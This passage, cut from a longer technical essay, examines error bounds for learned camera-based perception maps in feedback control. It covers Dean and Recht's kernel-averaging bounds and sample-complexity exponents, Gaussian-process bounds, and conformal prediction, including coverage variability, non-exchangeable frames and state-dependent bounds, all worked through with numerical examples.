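At step 1, a correct output would have kept the system at 0.5 metres. The output of zero lets it move to the edge of the interval, where the map stops working, and from there its position grows by 20% per step. The paper gives this growth as a^(k − 1) times the faulty position. But its targets put the state at r at step 2, so for a controller like this one the position is r · a^(k − 2), and the system diverges under either formula.

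A single point has zero length, so the average error over randomly chosen positions is zero, and any error bound has 100% coverage. These figures therefore can't support a guarantee that holds for every sequence of targets. But the example is little evidence of how often such failures happen. Someone has to choose targets that land exactly on the faulty point, and any random disturbance with a continuous distribution would make the system miss it. The failure also depends on the map being useless beyond 1 metre. If it worked there, the controller would bring the system back to 0.2 metres at the next step.

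Trained networks have a milder version of the same problem. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

A limit on the error's slope rules out isolated faults. If the error can change by at most 1 metre per metre of position, an error of 0.5 metres at one point means the error is at least 0.25 metres everywhere within 25 centimetres of that point. These positions make up a quarter of the interval, so a modest number of test images would reveal the fault.

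### Averaging the labels of similar images

Dean and Recht use smoothness in this way, with a perception map that is simple enough to analyse. Given a new image z, it finds the training images that resemble z and averages their labelled positions:

ĥ(z) = Σ κ(zₜ, z) yₜ / s(z), with s(z) = Σ κ(zₜ, z).

Here zₜ is a training image and yₜ is its label, which comes from a second, noisier position sensor available only during training. The weight κ lies between 0 and 1 and is zero when z and zₜ differ by more than the bandwidth γ, so the sum s(z) is roughly the number of training images that resemble z. This weighted average of the labels is called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator.

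Its error has two sources. The averaged images come from slightly different positions, and their labels are noisy. For a given image, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ γL + (σ/√s(z)) × √log(p²√s(z)/δ).

L is the most that the position can change per unit of difference between images, and σ is the largest possible label error. The measurement dimension p is the number of state coordinates that determine the image. (In this section, p does not stand for the perception map.)

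Suppose p = 2 and δ = 5%, labels are accurate to 10 centimetres, and 100 training images within the bandwidth come from positions up to 5 centimetres away. The smoothness term is then 5 centimetres and the noise term is 2.6 centimetres. Halving the bandwidth halves the smoothness term, but in two dimensions it leaves only a quarter of the images, so the noise term rises to 4.9 centimetres. The total falls only from 7.6 to 7.4 centimetres, and only more data can reduce it substantially.

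For the bound to hold everywhere, every position needs enough training images nearby. Dean and Recht's sampling scheme resets the system before each run, picks a target position uniformly at random, steers the system there using the noisy sensor, and records one image with its label. Noise and the unknown starting state make the system miss its target by a limited distance, so the scheme also samples a margin around the region.

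The inequality holds for a single image, but the region contains infinitely many, so the proof uses a covering argument. It places a fine grid over the region, divides δ among the grid points, and uses smoothness to extend the bound to the positions in between. A region 2 metres wide in each of two directions has about 4 million grid points at a spacing of 1 millimetre. The number of points appears only inside a logarithm, so such a fine grid adds little to the amount of data needed. Most of the data requirement comes from having to collect images near every position.

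### From the error bound to the closed loop

The closed-loop result needs only one more step. Dean and Recht measure the cost of a drive by its largest deviation from the target or its largest control input, each suitably weighted. They compare a controller that trusts the learned map with the same controller given perfect perception. The cost gap is at most the uniform error bound times the loop's sensitivity to measurement errors, a version of the error gain G that uses the same weights. With the best bandwidth, it is at most

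4L′rₘₐₓ × (4p²σ⁴/T)^(1/(p+4)) × √log(T²/δ) × sensitivity,

where T is the number of training images and rₘₐₓ is the farthest the system would go from the centre of the region with perfect perception. L′ compares the positions where the image changes fastest with those where it changes slowest, and is at least 1.

The cost gap shrinks like T^(−1/(p+4)). Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 2^(p+4) times as many images.

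This bound applies only if the perception errors cannot push the system out of the region where the map is accurate. The paper turns this requirement into a minimum number of images:

T ≥ 4p²σ⁴ × (10L′G√log(T²/δ))^(p+4).

Let p = 2, rₘₐₓ = 1 metre, δ = 5% and L′ = G = 1. With labels accurate to 10 centimetres (σ = 0.1), the condition becomes T ≥ 1,600 × log(20T²)³, which requires about 100 million images. The guaranteed error is then 40 centimetres, four times the largest error of the sensor that supplied the labels. Reducing it to 20 centimetres would take more than 6 billion images.

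With labels accurate to 1 centimetre, the same formula gives only 650 images, but that is not enough, because the proof also relies on conditions that appear only in the paper's appendix, and some of them become stricter as the noise falls. One requires 5.8 million images at this noise level, assuming weights that fall linearly with the difference between images. Another ensures that enough images lie within the bandwidth, and requires roughly 500 million if derived from the theorem, because the prescribed bandwidth narrows as the labels improve. The printed version of this condition gives a smaller number, but it doesn't follow from the preceding steps. More accurate labels don't actually require more data, because labels accurate to 1 centimetre are also accurate to 6 centimetres, and with σ = 0.06 all the conditions hold at about 11 million images.

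These numbers come from a chain of worst-case inequalities, so the actual error would probably be much smaller than the bound, even with far fewer images. The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of images needed grows with the number of dimensions.

### Where the exponent comes from

Even the growth rate is somewhat pessimistic. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, showed that when a function's slope is bounded and nothing more is assumed about its smoothness, the largest error of the best possible estimate from noisy samples shrinks like T^(−1/(p+2)), apart from a logarithm. Halving that error takes 2^(p+2) times as much data, a quarter of the factor that Dean and Recht's bound implies.

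The difference comes from a single step in their proof. Let n stand for their lower limit on the expected number of training images near a given position, which is proportional to Tγ^p. The proof first shows that the actual number is very likely at least n/2. It then replaces this by √n/2, which is also true when n is at least 1, but much weaker when n is large. The noise term consequently shrinks like 1/n^(1/4) when it could shrink like 1/√n. Setting it equal to the smoothness term gives

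- with √n/2: γ proportional to T^(−1/(p+4))
- with n/2: γ proportional to T^(−1/(p+2)).

Keeping n/2 therefore gives Stone's rate for the same simple perception map, again up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor of four comes from a weakness in the proof, not the method.

Removing the label noise would reduce the number of samples needed by another factor of four, but that number would still grow exponentially with the dimension p. In a region that extends 1 metre to each side in every dimension, some position is at least T^(−1/p) metres from the nearest of T samples. With 2,000 samples, this distance is 2 centimetres in two dimensions and 28 centimetres in six. If only the function's slope is limited, the possible error grows in proportion to this distance, and halving the distance takes 2^p times as many samples. Choosing the sample points cleverly does not help much. Kohler (2013),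 in *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems*, found the same rate for the average error even when the learner receives exact values and picks each sample point after seeing the earlier ones.

| Measurement dimension p | Dean and Recht's bound | Best possible with noisy labels | Best possible with exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
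| 6 | 1,024 | 256 | 64 |

The entries are the factors by which the data must grow to halve the error.

Stone showed that, for functions of a given smoothness, the average error shrinks at the same rate as the largest error, apart from a logarithmic factor. If only the function's slope is limited, learning it well on average therefore takes exponentially many samples, as bounding its largest error does. Dean and Recht contrast the exponential number of samples needed for uniform bounds with the smaller number needed for the usual bounds on average error, but in this setting the exponential number comes from assuming so little about the function.

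Stronger smoothness reduces the amount of data needed. If the function has m bounded derivatives, then by Stone's rate, halving the error takes 2^(2+p/m) times as much data. In six dimensions (p = 6), this factor is 256 for m = 1, 32 for m = 2 and 16 for m = 3. An engineer would need a reason to believe that the perception map's target is this smooth, and in real scenes it may not be. For instance, when a parked van begins to hide a lane marking, a small movement of the car can remove most of the information about its position.

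Other assumptions do make uniform bounds much more expensive than average ones. Berner and colleagues assume that the unknown function is itself a neural network with a known number of layers and a limit on its weights. Standard theory then gives a small average error from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the input dimension d. For an error of at most 1/1,024 at every input, Berner and colleagues prove that any method needs at least

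2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples, where c limits the size of the weights and L is the number of layers. With two inputs, seven layers and weights up to 2, this is already about 4 trillion. Networks with such weights can be extremely steep, so knowing the architecture says very little about what happens between samples. The result is a worst case over all these networks and over inputs that fill a whole cube. The images from a single scene fill only a p-dimensional surface within the set of all possible images, so d in this formula should not be read as the number of pixels.

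### What counts as a dimension

Dean and Recht assume that each state produces exactly one image. On a real road, the weather, the light and other traffic also affect the image, so they add coordinates. A car's offset and heading alone give p = 2. The height and direction of the sun, the intensity of the rain and the distance to the vehicle ahead bring this to p = 6. Dividing each coordinate into 20 steps gives 400 combinations for p = 2 and 64 million for p = 6. Every further vehicle adds at least two coordinates.

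The controller doesn't need to know the height of the sun, so comparing images in a way that ignores sunlight would remove those coordinates. Pretrained image features are partly meant to do this. Dean and Recht tried blurring, edge filters and features from a pretrained network in place of raw pixels, and saw no benefit. Their scene was fixed, however, so there were no lighting changes for these methods to remove.

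The constant L′ matters nearly as much as the dimension. For p = 2, the minimum number of images grows with the sixth power of L′. On a road that is textured except for one stretch of plain asphalt, the image might change ten times as fast per metre in some places as in others, which would raise the minimum a million-fold. If two neighbouring lanes look almost alike, L′ is larger still. The perception map and controller work without values for these constants, but nobody can calculate the error bound in centimetres without them. Dean and Recht say the constant L in the smoothness term is difficult to measure.

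The labels need zero-mean errors with a known limit, because averaging more images does not reduce a constant label error.

The sampling scheme is also hard to carry out with a car. To cover everything the closed loop might do, the theorem requires samples from positions up to twice as far from the centre as the car would go with perfect perception. If the car would go 1 metre off centre with perfect perception, it has to be driven 2 metres off centre, onto the lane line, millions of times from independent starts. This is possible on a closed track or in a simulator, but simulator data support the bound only if the simulated images match those from the real camera.

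### Two simulations with 2,000 images

Dean and Recht tested the idea in CARLA with a drone whose camera looks straight down from 40 metres and a car with a dashboard camera. Each image consists of 360,000 numbers. Both vehicles move like a hovercraft, with independent motion in two directions. The drone's image depends only on its position, so p = 2. The car's image also depends on its heading, so p = 3.

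During training, each vehicle moved in circles of different radii for 2,000 steps, without resets or random targets. For the drone, the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in units of 20 metres, or 20 centimetres, and was clipped only at ±1, which is 100 standard deviations. If σ were set to that limit, the minimum-sample condition would require more than 3 trillion images, even with L′ and G set to 1. The simulations therefore test whether the approach can work without its guarantee.

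One experiment compared the averaging map with kernel ridge regression (another method based on image similarity) and two methods that match visual features. These were visual odometry, which used a fixed set of stored images, and the full ORB-SLAM program, which keeps adding new images to its map as it runs. On a grid of 2,500 positions, the three methods that did not add new images had small errors near the training data and larger ones elsewhere. Visual odometry was very accurate at many positions but badly wrong where feature matching failed. ORB-SLAM also did well far from the training data, except where a building, wall or statue blocked the view.

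In the closed loop, the drone with the averaging map followed an ellipse with semi-axes of 38 and 40 metres, which lay inside the ring it had sampled. When one semi-axis was shortened to 32 metres, part of the ellipse fell inside the ring's inner edge at 35 metres. Errors grew as the drone entered this sparsely sampled area, and it then flew out of the training region altogether. It briefly regained accurate perception but did not recover.

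The car failed on an ellipse that stayed within the sampled positions. During training it had always passed a given place with nearly the same heading. A small deviation from the ellipse changed the heading, so the camera captured a view unlike any in the training data. The errors then grew until the car left the region. With ORB-SLAM, the car followed the same ellipse. The paper shows one run for each case, so these failures illustrate the mechanism but give no failure rates. They show that dense sampling of positions can be useless when headings are poorly sampled, and that a plot of the sampled positions doesn't reveal the missing headings.

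### Starting from a known class of functions

Restricting the possible perception maps in advance can reduce the amount of data needed. *Learning the Linear Quadratic Regulator from Nonlinear Observations* (Mhammedi, Foster and colleagues, 2020) studies a system with linear dynamics and camera-like observations. The learner receives a list of candidate maps, one of which is exactly right. It doesn't know the dynamics, and it gets the cost at each step instead of position labels.

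The number of training runs it needs is proportional to

(number of states + number of inputs)^16 × (length of a run)^4 × log(number of candidates) / ε^6,

where ε is the permitted excess in the average cost. Halving ε takes 64 times the data whatever the dimension, and the number of pixels does not appear. For the lane-keeping car, with four states and one input, the first factor is already about 150 billion. The growth is polynomial, but nobody could collect that much data, so this result also establishes what is possible in principle.

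The approach does not need a uniform bound. A map trained on one set of drives may fail on the drives that its own controller produces, so the algorithm trains a separate map for each time step. It runs the system up to that step with the maps already learned, then trains the next map on the states that occur there. Each map therefore only has to be accurate on average over those states.

The guarantee is correspondingly narrower. It covers the average cost over runs of a fixed length, and Dean and Recht object that it does not address stability. It also requires the system to be stable without control and its disturbances to be Gaussian.

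Unlike Dean and Recht, Mhammedi and colleagues allow many different images for the same state, so the weather can change as long as every image still determines the state. Noise in the observations can violate this assumption, as fog would by hiding part of the lane marking. The number of runs needed can then grow exponentially, even with one state and only two candidate maps. It grows at least as fast as 2 to the power (1/ε)^(2/3), which is, up to a constant factor, about 3 million for ε = 0.01 and 10³⁰ for ε = 0.001.

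### Gaussian-process bounds

An engineer can also assume more about how the function varies. Gaussian processes express this assumption through a kernel that specifies how closely the function's values at two points are related. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every point x is at most

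√β × (predicted standard deviation at x) + a small correction, with β = 2 log(M/δ).

M is the number of grid points in a covering argument like Dean and Recht's. For a region 2 metres wide in each dimension, a grid spacing of 1 millimetre and δ = 5%, the multiplier √β is 6.0 in two dimensions and 9.9 in six, an increase of only two thirds. But the predicted standard deviation stays large wherever there are no data nearby, and six dimensions are still hard to fill with data. The kernel determines what counts as nearby. With a kernel that models the function as varying over metres rather than centimetres, a few samples per dimension may be enough.

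The result depends on choosing the right kernel. Lederer and colleagues assume that the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and that the label noise is Gaussian and independent. A later paper, *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), proves that the bound shrinks to zero under weak conditions on where the data lie, and stresses how much the bound depends on suitable kernel parameters. A kernel that is too smooth produces narrow bounds that may be false. Most standard kernels assign almost no probability to a function with sudden jumps, such as an image detector that switches to the neighbouring lane line.

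Another family of bounds replaces the assumption of a random draw with a known limit B on a norm that measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. The newest bound of this kind, in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026), is the sum of B times the uncertainty from missing data and an allowance for label noise. The paper compares this bound with one that Fiedler and colleagues published in 2021. The multiplier for the noise grows with the square root of the number of samples in the 2021 bound, but only logarithmically in the new one.

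The improvement appears mainly with large datasets. In simulations with up to 1,000 samples and one to three input dimensions, Fiedler and colleagues' bound was up to 7.5% tighter than the new bound when data were scarce, but looser when data were plentiful. In a one-dimensional control problem, the new bound eventually let the controller find a provably safe action in more states, but none of these tests involved images.

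Teutsch and colleagues also cover correlated and heavy-tailed label errors, which matter if the labels come from another imperfect sensor. Correlated errors only require a known limit on their covariance matrix. For heavy-tailed errors, if an engineer knows only the variance, the multiplier grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of with its logarithm. For a fixed dataset, a grid of 2 million points and δ = 5%, it rises from about 6 to almost 9,000. Discarding labels beyond a chosen size restores the logarithmic growth but requires a limit on the function itself, which is easy to give for a car's position in a lane.

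### Sampling only where the task goes

The remaining way to save data is to cover a smaller region. A car on a known route needs no images from the rest of the city, and one that never turns more than 10 degrees from the lane direction needs only an eighteenth of the headings in a full circle. Dean and Recht suggest goal-oriented data collection as future work. Their training circles already limit the region to a ring that covers about a quarter of the square on which they tested the maps.

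Sampling a smaller region reduces the amount of data needed by a constant factor but does not change the exponent, unless some coordinate hardly varies. The controller also has to keep the system inside the sampled region despite perception errors, which is harder when the region is smaller. The condition on slope and gain by Dean and colleagues ensures that the system stays inside. In the earlier lane-keeping example with G = 1, the sampled strip would have to extend at least 44 centimetres to each side, at every heading the car can have there.

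## Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

Conformal prediction needs far fewer images because it allows the error bound to fail sometimes. With 99 labelled images, it can give a bound with 99% coverage, regardless of how many coordinates affect the scene or how the errors are distributed. Its main weakness is that the 99% is an average over images, and a car in a feedback loop may spend a long time among the images for which the bound fails.

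### From ranked errors to a bound

The usual version, split conformal prediction, requires calibration data, meaning labelled images that played no part in training. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out the steps. The engineer runs the perception map on n calibration images, computes the size of each error and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error with rank

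⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted probability of a miss (an error beyond the bound) and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose nine calibration errors are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 11 and 40 centimetres. With α = 20%, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the bound is 11 centimetres. With α = 10%, the rank is 9 and the bound is 40 centimetres. With α = 5%, the rank rounds up to 10. There is no tenth error, so the bound is infinite.

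The proof assumes only that the n calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the r smallest with probability r/(n + 1). The argument still holds when the errors are biased or heavy-tailed or the network is poor, but the bound is larger.

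The bound is finite only if the rank is at most n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For α = 0.01 the minimum is 99 images, and the bound is then the largest of the 99 errors. For α = 0.001 the minimum is 999 images.

The engineer can include missed detections in the ranking by counting them as infinite errors. A map that detects the lane in only 90% of images then has no finite bound with 99% coverage. Leaving out the missed detections gives a finite bound, but only for images where the map produces an output. The ranked errors are differences between outputs and labels, so if the labels may be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, a bound on the true error has to be 5 centimetres larger.

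### How much the coverage varies between calibration sets

The guarantee of 99% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A particular set may happen to contain unusually small errors, and the bound is then too low. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the distribution of the coverage, which Vladimir Vovk first derived:

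coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

For n = 99 and α = 0.01, l is 1, and the coverage is below c with probability c⁹⁹. It is therefore below 99% for 37% of calibration sets and below 97% for 5% of them.

| Calibration images | Rank of the error used as the bound | Average miss rate | Miss rate exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 990 | 1% | 1.6% |
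| 9,999 | 9,900 | 1% | 1.2% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration images for most purposes. In their example, which targets 90% coverage, 1,000 images typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. Lower target miss rates need more data, because the actual miss rate varies by about 1/√(nα) of its average, where n is the number of calibration images and α is the target miss rate. With 1,000 images, this variation is about 10% of the average for α = 0.1, but 32% for α = 0.01 and 100% for α = 0.001.

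An engineer can use the Beta distribution to plan data collection, as *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) proposes for a controller's outlier detector. For example, if the bound is the largest of 299 calibration errors, it will cover at least 99% of new errors for 95% of calibration sets, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Checking the bound's coverage takes more data. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that a finite test set adds its own randomness. If the true coverage is 99%, the coverage measured on 1,000 test images will often fall anywhere from 98.4% to 99.6%.

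### From one image to a whole drive

A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames in an hour. If the engineer wants at most a 1% chance of even one miss during the hour, the simplest method is a union bound. It adds up the miss probabilities of all the frames, and the sum is an upper limit on the probability of at least one miss, however the misses depend on each other. Each frame may then contribute

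α = 0.01/108,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻⁸,

and a finite bound needs about 10.8 million calibration frames, or 100 hours of driving. At probabilities this small, engineers often replace some of the data with a model of the tail.

If frames were exchangeable, the union bound would be nearly tight. The error bound is the largest error in the 100 recorded hours, so it fails in the next hour only if that hour contains the largest error of all 101 hours, which has a probability of 1 in 101.

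In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) call union bounds over time steps overly conservative, which is correct when errors persist. If misses come in runs of 30 frames, the union bound counts each run 30 times and overstates the chance of at least one miss in an hour about thirtyfold.

### Why frames from one drive are not exchangeable

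Persistent errors also undermine the guarantee. In the earlier fog example, the map's errors have standard deviations of 2 centimetres in clear weather and 20 in fog. Suppose that one drive in ten takes place entirely in fog, and that an engineer calibrates on every frame of a single one-hour drive, with α = 0.01. Nine times out of ten the recorded drive is clear, and the bound is 5.2 centimetres. On a foggy drive, this bound holds for only 20% of frames. Averaged over both recorded and new drives, the coverage is 92% instead of 99%, and adding frames from the same drive to the 108,000 already in the calibration set would not fix this.

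A test can hide the problem if the engineer shuffles the recorded frames and uses half for calibration and half for testing. The two halves are then exchangeable, so the test confirms 99% coverage, but this result applies to further frames from that drive, not to a new drive.

One randomly chosen frame from each of 99 separate drives would satisfy the assumption, provided the new drive comes from the same mix of routes and weather. The engineer could also treat each drive as a single data point and rank the drives by their largest error. With 99 one-hour drives, the chance that the next drive's error ever exceeds the largest one recorded is at most 1%. This takes about as much driving as before, but only the drives have to be exchangeable, not the frames.

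Another approach adjusts the bound during operation, widening it when recent errors have exceeded it too often. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this for a system with unknown motion noise. Such a method requires measuring the actual error soon after each estimate, which a car cannot do if the camera is its only position sensor.

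### A bound that fails in every tunnel

Even with exchangeable data, the errors that exceed the bound may all occur in one place. Suppose a one-hour commute includes 36 seconds in a tunnel, which is 1% of the time. If the error exceeds the bound in every frame from the tunnel and in no other frame, the coverage is 99%, exactly as stated. More calibration data would make the estimate of the bound more precise but would not improve coverage in the tunnel.

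Statisticians distinguish average (or marginal) coverage from conditional coverage, which must hold for each individual input. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but wrong for everyone under 25.

In a less extreme case, a tenth of all frames are in fog, and a single bound with 99% coverage is 33 centimetres. This is more than six times as wide as necessary in clear weather, yet the error still exceeds it in one in ten foggy frames.

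The bound can be improved by making it depend on the image. If the network also outputs an estimate u(z) of its own uncertainty for image z, the engineer can rank the ratios |e|/u(z) instead of the errors e, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. If q is the ratio with the required rank, the error bound for a new image is q × u(z). When u(z) equals the true standard deviation of the error, the bound is 5 centimetres in clear weather and 52 in fog, with 99% coverage in both. But the guarantee still holds only on average. If the network detects the wrong line in every tunnel and outputs a small u(z) there, the bound fails in tunnels as before.

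Angelopoulos and Bates suggest checking for such failures by measuring coverage separately in each group of images and reporting the lowest value. This check would reveal the low coverage in the tunnel if the tester had made tunnel images one of the groups.

### What no method can guarantee

Conditional coverage for every image would remove the need to choose groups, but it is impossible to guarantee with useful intervals without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. The only exceptions are inputs with a positive probability of recurring exactly, and camera images practically never recur exactly.

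The reason resembles Dean and Recht's example of a map with a single faulty point. A finite calibration set almost certainly lacks the image the car is about to see, so the data cannot rule out an enormous error at that image, and a method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for one. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), similar results hold for estimating the mean or median of the output at a given input, so estimating only the typical error in a tunnel does not avoid the problem.

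Barber and colleagues then tried the weaker requirement that coverage be at least 1 − α within every group of inputs with probability at least δ. An engineer can meet it crudely by calibrating for an overall miss probability of αδ, because even if all the misses fall into one group of probability δ, the miss rate within that group is at most αδ/δ = α.

The commuter's tunnel has δ = 0.01, so 99% coverage inside it requires 99.99% coverage overall and at least 9,999 calibration images. If the errors are Gaussian with the same spread everywhere, the bound grows from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations. If they follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the bound becomes almost five times as wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method that must cover every group of that size can do substantially better than this crude one.

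Their theorem allows any group, such as a collection of unrelated images on which the map fails. More useful guarantees are possible for a limited family of groups. Barber and colleagues measure how varied a family is by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which its groups can pick out every possible subset. For groups of inputs that lie within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is one more than the number of coordinates. If the engineer groups images by two coordinates, such as the estimated offset and heading, the VC dimension is 3. If images could vary freely in all of the 156,000 numbers they contain, the VC dimension would be 156,001, and no method could beat the crude method with fewer than about 78,000 images.

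### What dividing the state space costs

The simplest limited family is a fixed list of non-overlapping groups. The engineer sorts the calibration images into these groups and computes a separate conformal bound for each. To use these bounds, the controller has to identify the current image's group, so the groups must be defined by quantities available during operation, such as the estimated offset or the image's brightness.

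Dividing three coordinates into ten steps each gives 1,000 cells. With α = 0.001, each cell needs at least 999 images, so the total is about a million. Six coordinates would give a million cells and need about a billion images. The number of images needed for a single conformal guarantee does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the total needed for a separate guarantee in each cell grows exponentially with it. These guarantees do not need the smoothness assumption behind a bound at every state, but the coverage within each cell is still only an average.

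These totals also assume that every cell receives the same number of images. If one frame in 10,000 of ordinary driving falls in a particular cell, collecting 999 images for that cell takes about 10 million frames. Miss rates will also vary by chance across the 1,000 cells, because each has its own calibration set. The Beta distribution implies that the worst cell will typically have a miss rate of about 0.7%, seven times the stated value.

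The data requirements multiply when the guarantee must hold for a whole drive as well as for every cell. The faulty perception map in the earlier example kept the car at one offset indefinitely, so a car could spend an hour in a single cell. A union bound over the frames in that hour requires 10.8 million images per cell, or 10.8 billion images (100,000 hours of recording) for 1,000 cells.

### Seven regions and a car in a valley

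Waite and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using a few carefully placed regions and a guarantee that covers a whole trajectory. They divide the state space into M regions and record the largest perception error in each region for each calibration trajectory. For each region, they then rank these largest errors and compute a conformal bound with α/M in place of α. The union bound then sums over the M regions instead of all the time steps.

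They tested this on mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. A neural network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the true speed. The network had been trained on images with varying contrast, but the test images were blurred, which made the network's errors much larger in some places than in others. With α = 0.05 and seven regions, a finite bound needs at least 139 trajectories, whereas a union bound over the 90 time steps would need about 1,800.

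Waite and colleagues set aside half of their 4,000 simulated trajectories for testing and used 500 of the rest to place the regions and 1,500 to compute the bounds. They chose the region boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best solutions found so far, to make the bounds tight where the car spent most of its time. They gave extra weight to early errors because these enlarge the range of possible states at every later step.

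A verification program then calculated the full range of positions the car could reach if the errors stayed within the bounds. The table gives the greatest width of this range, on a track 1.8 units long.

| Method | Greatest width of the reachable range |
|---|---|
| one bound for all states | 0.939 |
| separate bounds for each time step, calibrated jointly | 0.225 |
| two optimized regions | 0.456 |
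| three optimized regions | 0.203 |
| seven optimized regions | 0.115 |
| seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |

Seven optimized regions gave half the width of the best earlier method, which let the bound vary with time. The calculation took about five times as long, 5,249 seconds instead of 1,044, because it had to split any range that overlapped several regions. Equal regions gave erratic results, with a width of 0.230 for four regions but 0.520 for five, so the position of the boundaries mattered as much as their number.

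The method guarantees that at least 95% of new trajectories stay within the calculated ranges from start to finish. It does not guarantee the same coverage among only the trajectories that enter a particular region. For each region, the wider guarantee limits the probability that a trajectory exceeds the bound there to 0.05/7, or about 0.7%. If only 0.5% of trajectories enter a region, the error there could exceed the bound every time without violating the guarantee, as in the tunnel. Choosing the best of 24 combinations of settings after seeing the results also weakens the 95% guarantee slightly, though using 1,500 trajectories probably keeps this effect small.

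The example is also easy because the network estimates only one number. Estimating more coordinates would require more regions, and the range of possible states would overlap more of them. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops the approach further and reports tighter results than earlier methods in two case studies.

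### A guarantee that shrinks with every update

Assuming smoothness is another way around the impossibility theorem. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, place a grid over the state space and collect repeated noisy measurements at each grid point. They compute a conformal bound for each point, take the largest, and add

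(LₛLₘ + 1) × ε,

where ε is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, Lₛ limits how fast the sensor's readings change with the state, and Lₘ limits how fast the map's output changes with the readings. The result has coverage of at least 1 − α at every state, not only on average. The price is a grid that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

Measuring exactly the same state many times practically requires a simulator, whose errors may differ from those of the real sensor. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest handling this gap with robust conformal prediction, which allows for a difference between calibration data and operating data.

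Yang and colleagues built their bound into the kind of control barrier function that Dean, Taylor and colleagues designed for uncertain measurements. They tested it on a simulated one-tenth-scale car in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. A neural network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 laser beams, and the noise on each beam was always positive, so it was neither Gaussian nor centred on zero. They calibrated the bound on 12,500 samples, and with α = 0.25 it was 0.34. The car stayed safe in 93% of 100 runs of 30 seconds each, compared with 16% for a controller that treated the estimates as exact.

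The safety guarantee is much weaker than this result. Yang and colleagues prove that a run with m control updates is safe with probability at least (1 − α)ᵐ. The controller has to update before the error bound plus the car's movement since the last measurement exceeds a chosen margin of 0.35. The error bound leaves only 0.01 of that margin for movement, so at the car's top speed of about 1.4 metres per second, the controller has to update every 7 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 times in a run. The guaranteed probability falls below 2% after a tenth of a second and below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ by the end of the run.

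The guarantee therefore does not explain the 93%. A more likely reason is that most misses were harmless, because the car was far from the wall or the next measurement corrected the mistake. To guarantee 99% for the whole run, α would have to be about 2.4 in a million, which requires about 420,000 measurements at every grid point. The formula (1 − α)ᵐ also holds only if the noise is independent at each update. If errors persist, only the union bound 1 − mα holds, and with α = 0.25 it reaches zero after four updates.

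### Shielding: acting only when every possible state allows it

A controller can also use the uncertainty to rule out actions. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, do this for a simulated aircraft following a taxiway's centre line. They divide its position into five steps and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. Conformal prediction turns the network's output into a set of states that contains the true one with a stated probability. A shield then permits an action (left, right or straight on) only if it is acceptable for every state in the set.

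The shield accepts an action if the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps stays below a limit, assuming perfect perception and the best possible actions afterwards. Scarbro and colleagues use limits of 10%, 20% or 30%. If the set contains both the left and the right edge of the taxiway, steering left is unacceptable in the first state and steering right in the second. If going straight on is also too risky, no action remains and the aircraft is stuck.

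The data were 5,500 images from the camera of a small wheeled robot, which stood in for the aircraft in the simulator. Scarbro and colleagues used 15% of the images (825) for calibration and another 15% for testing, and tried coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage made failures rarer, but it also enlarged the sets, so the aircraft got stuck more often. With 95% coverage, the aircraft completed its task more often than with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate, but with 99% or more it did so less often, mostly because it got stuck.

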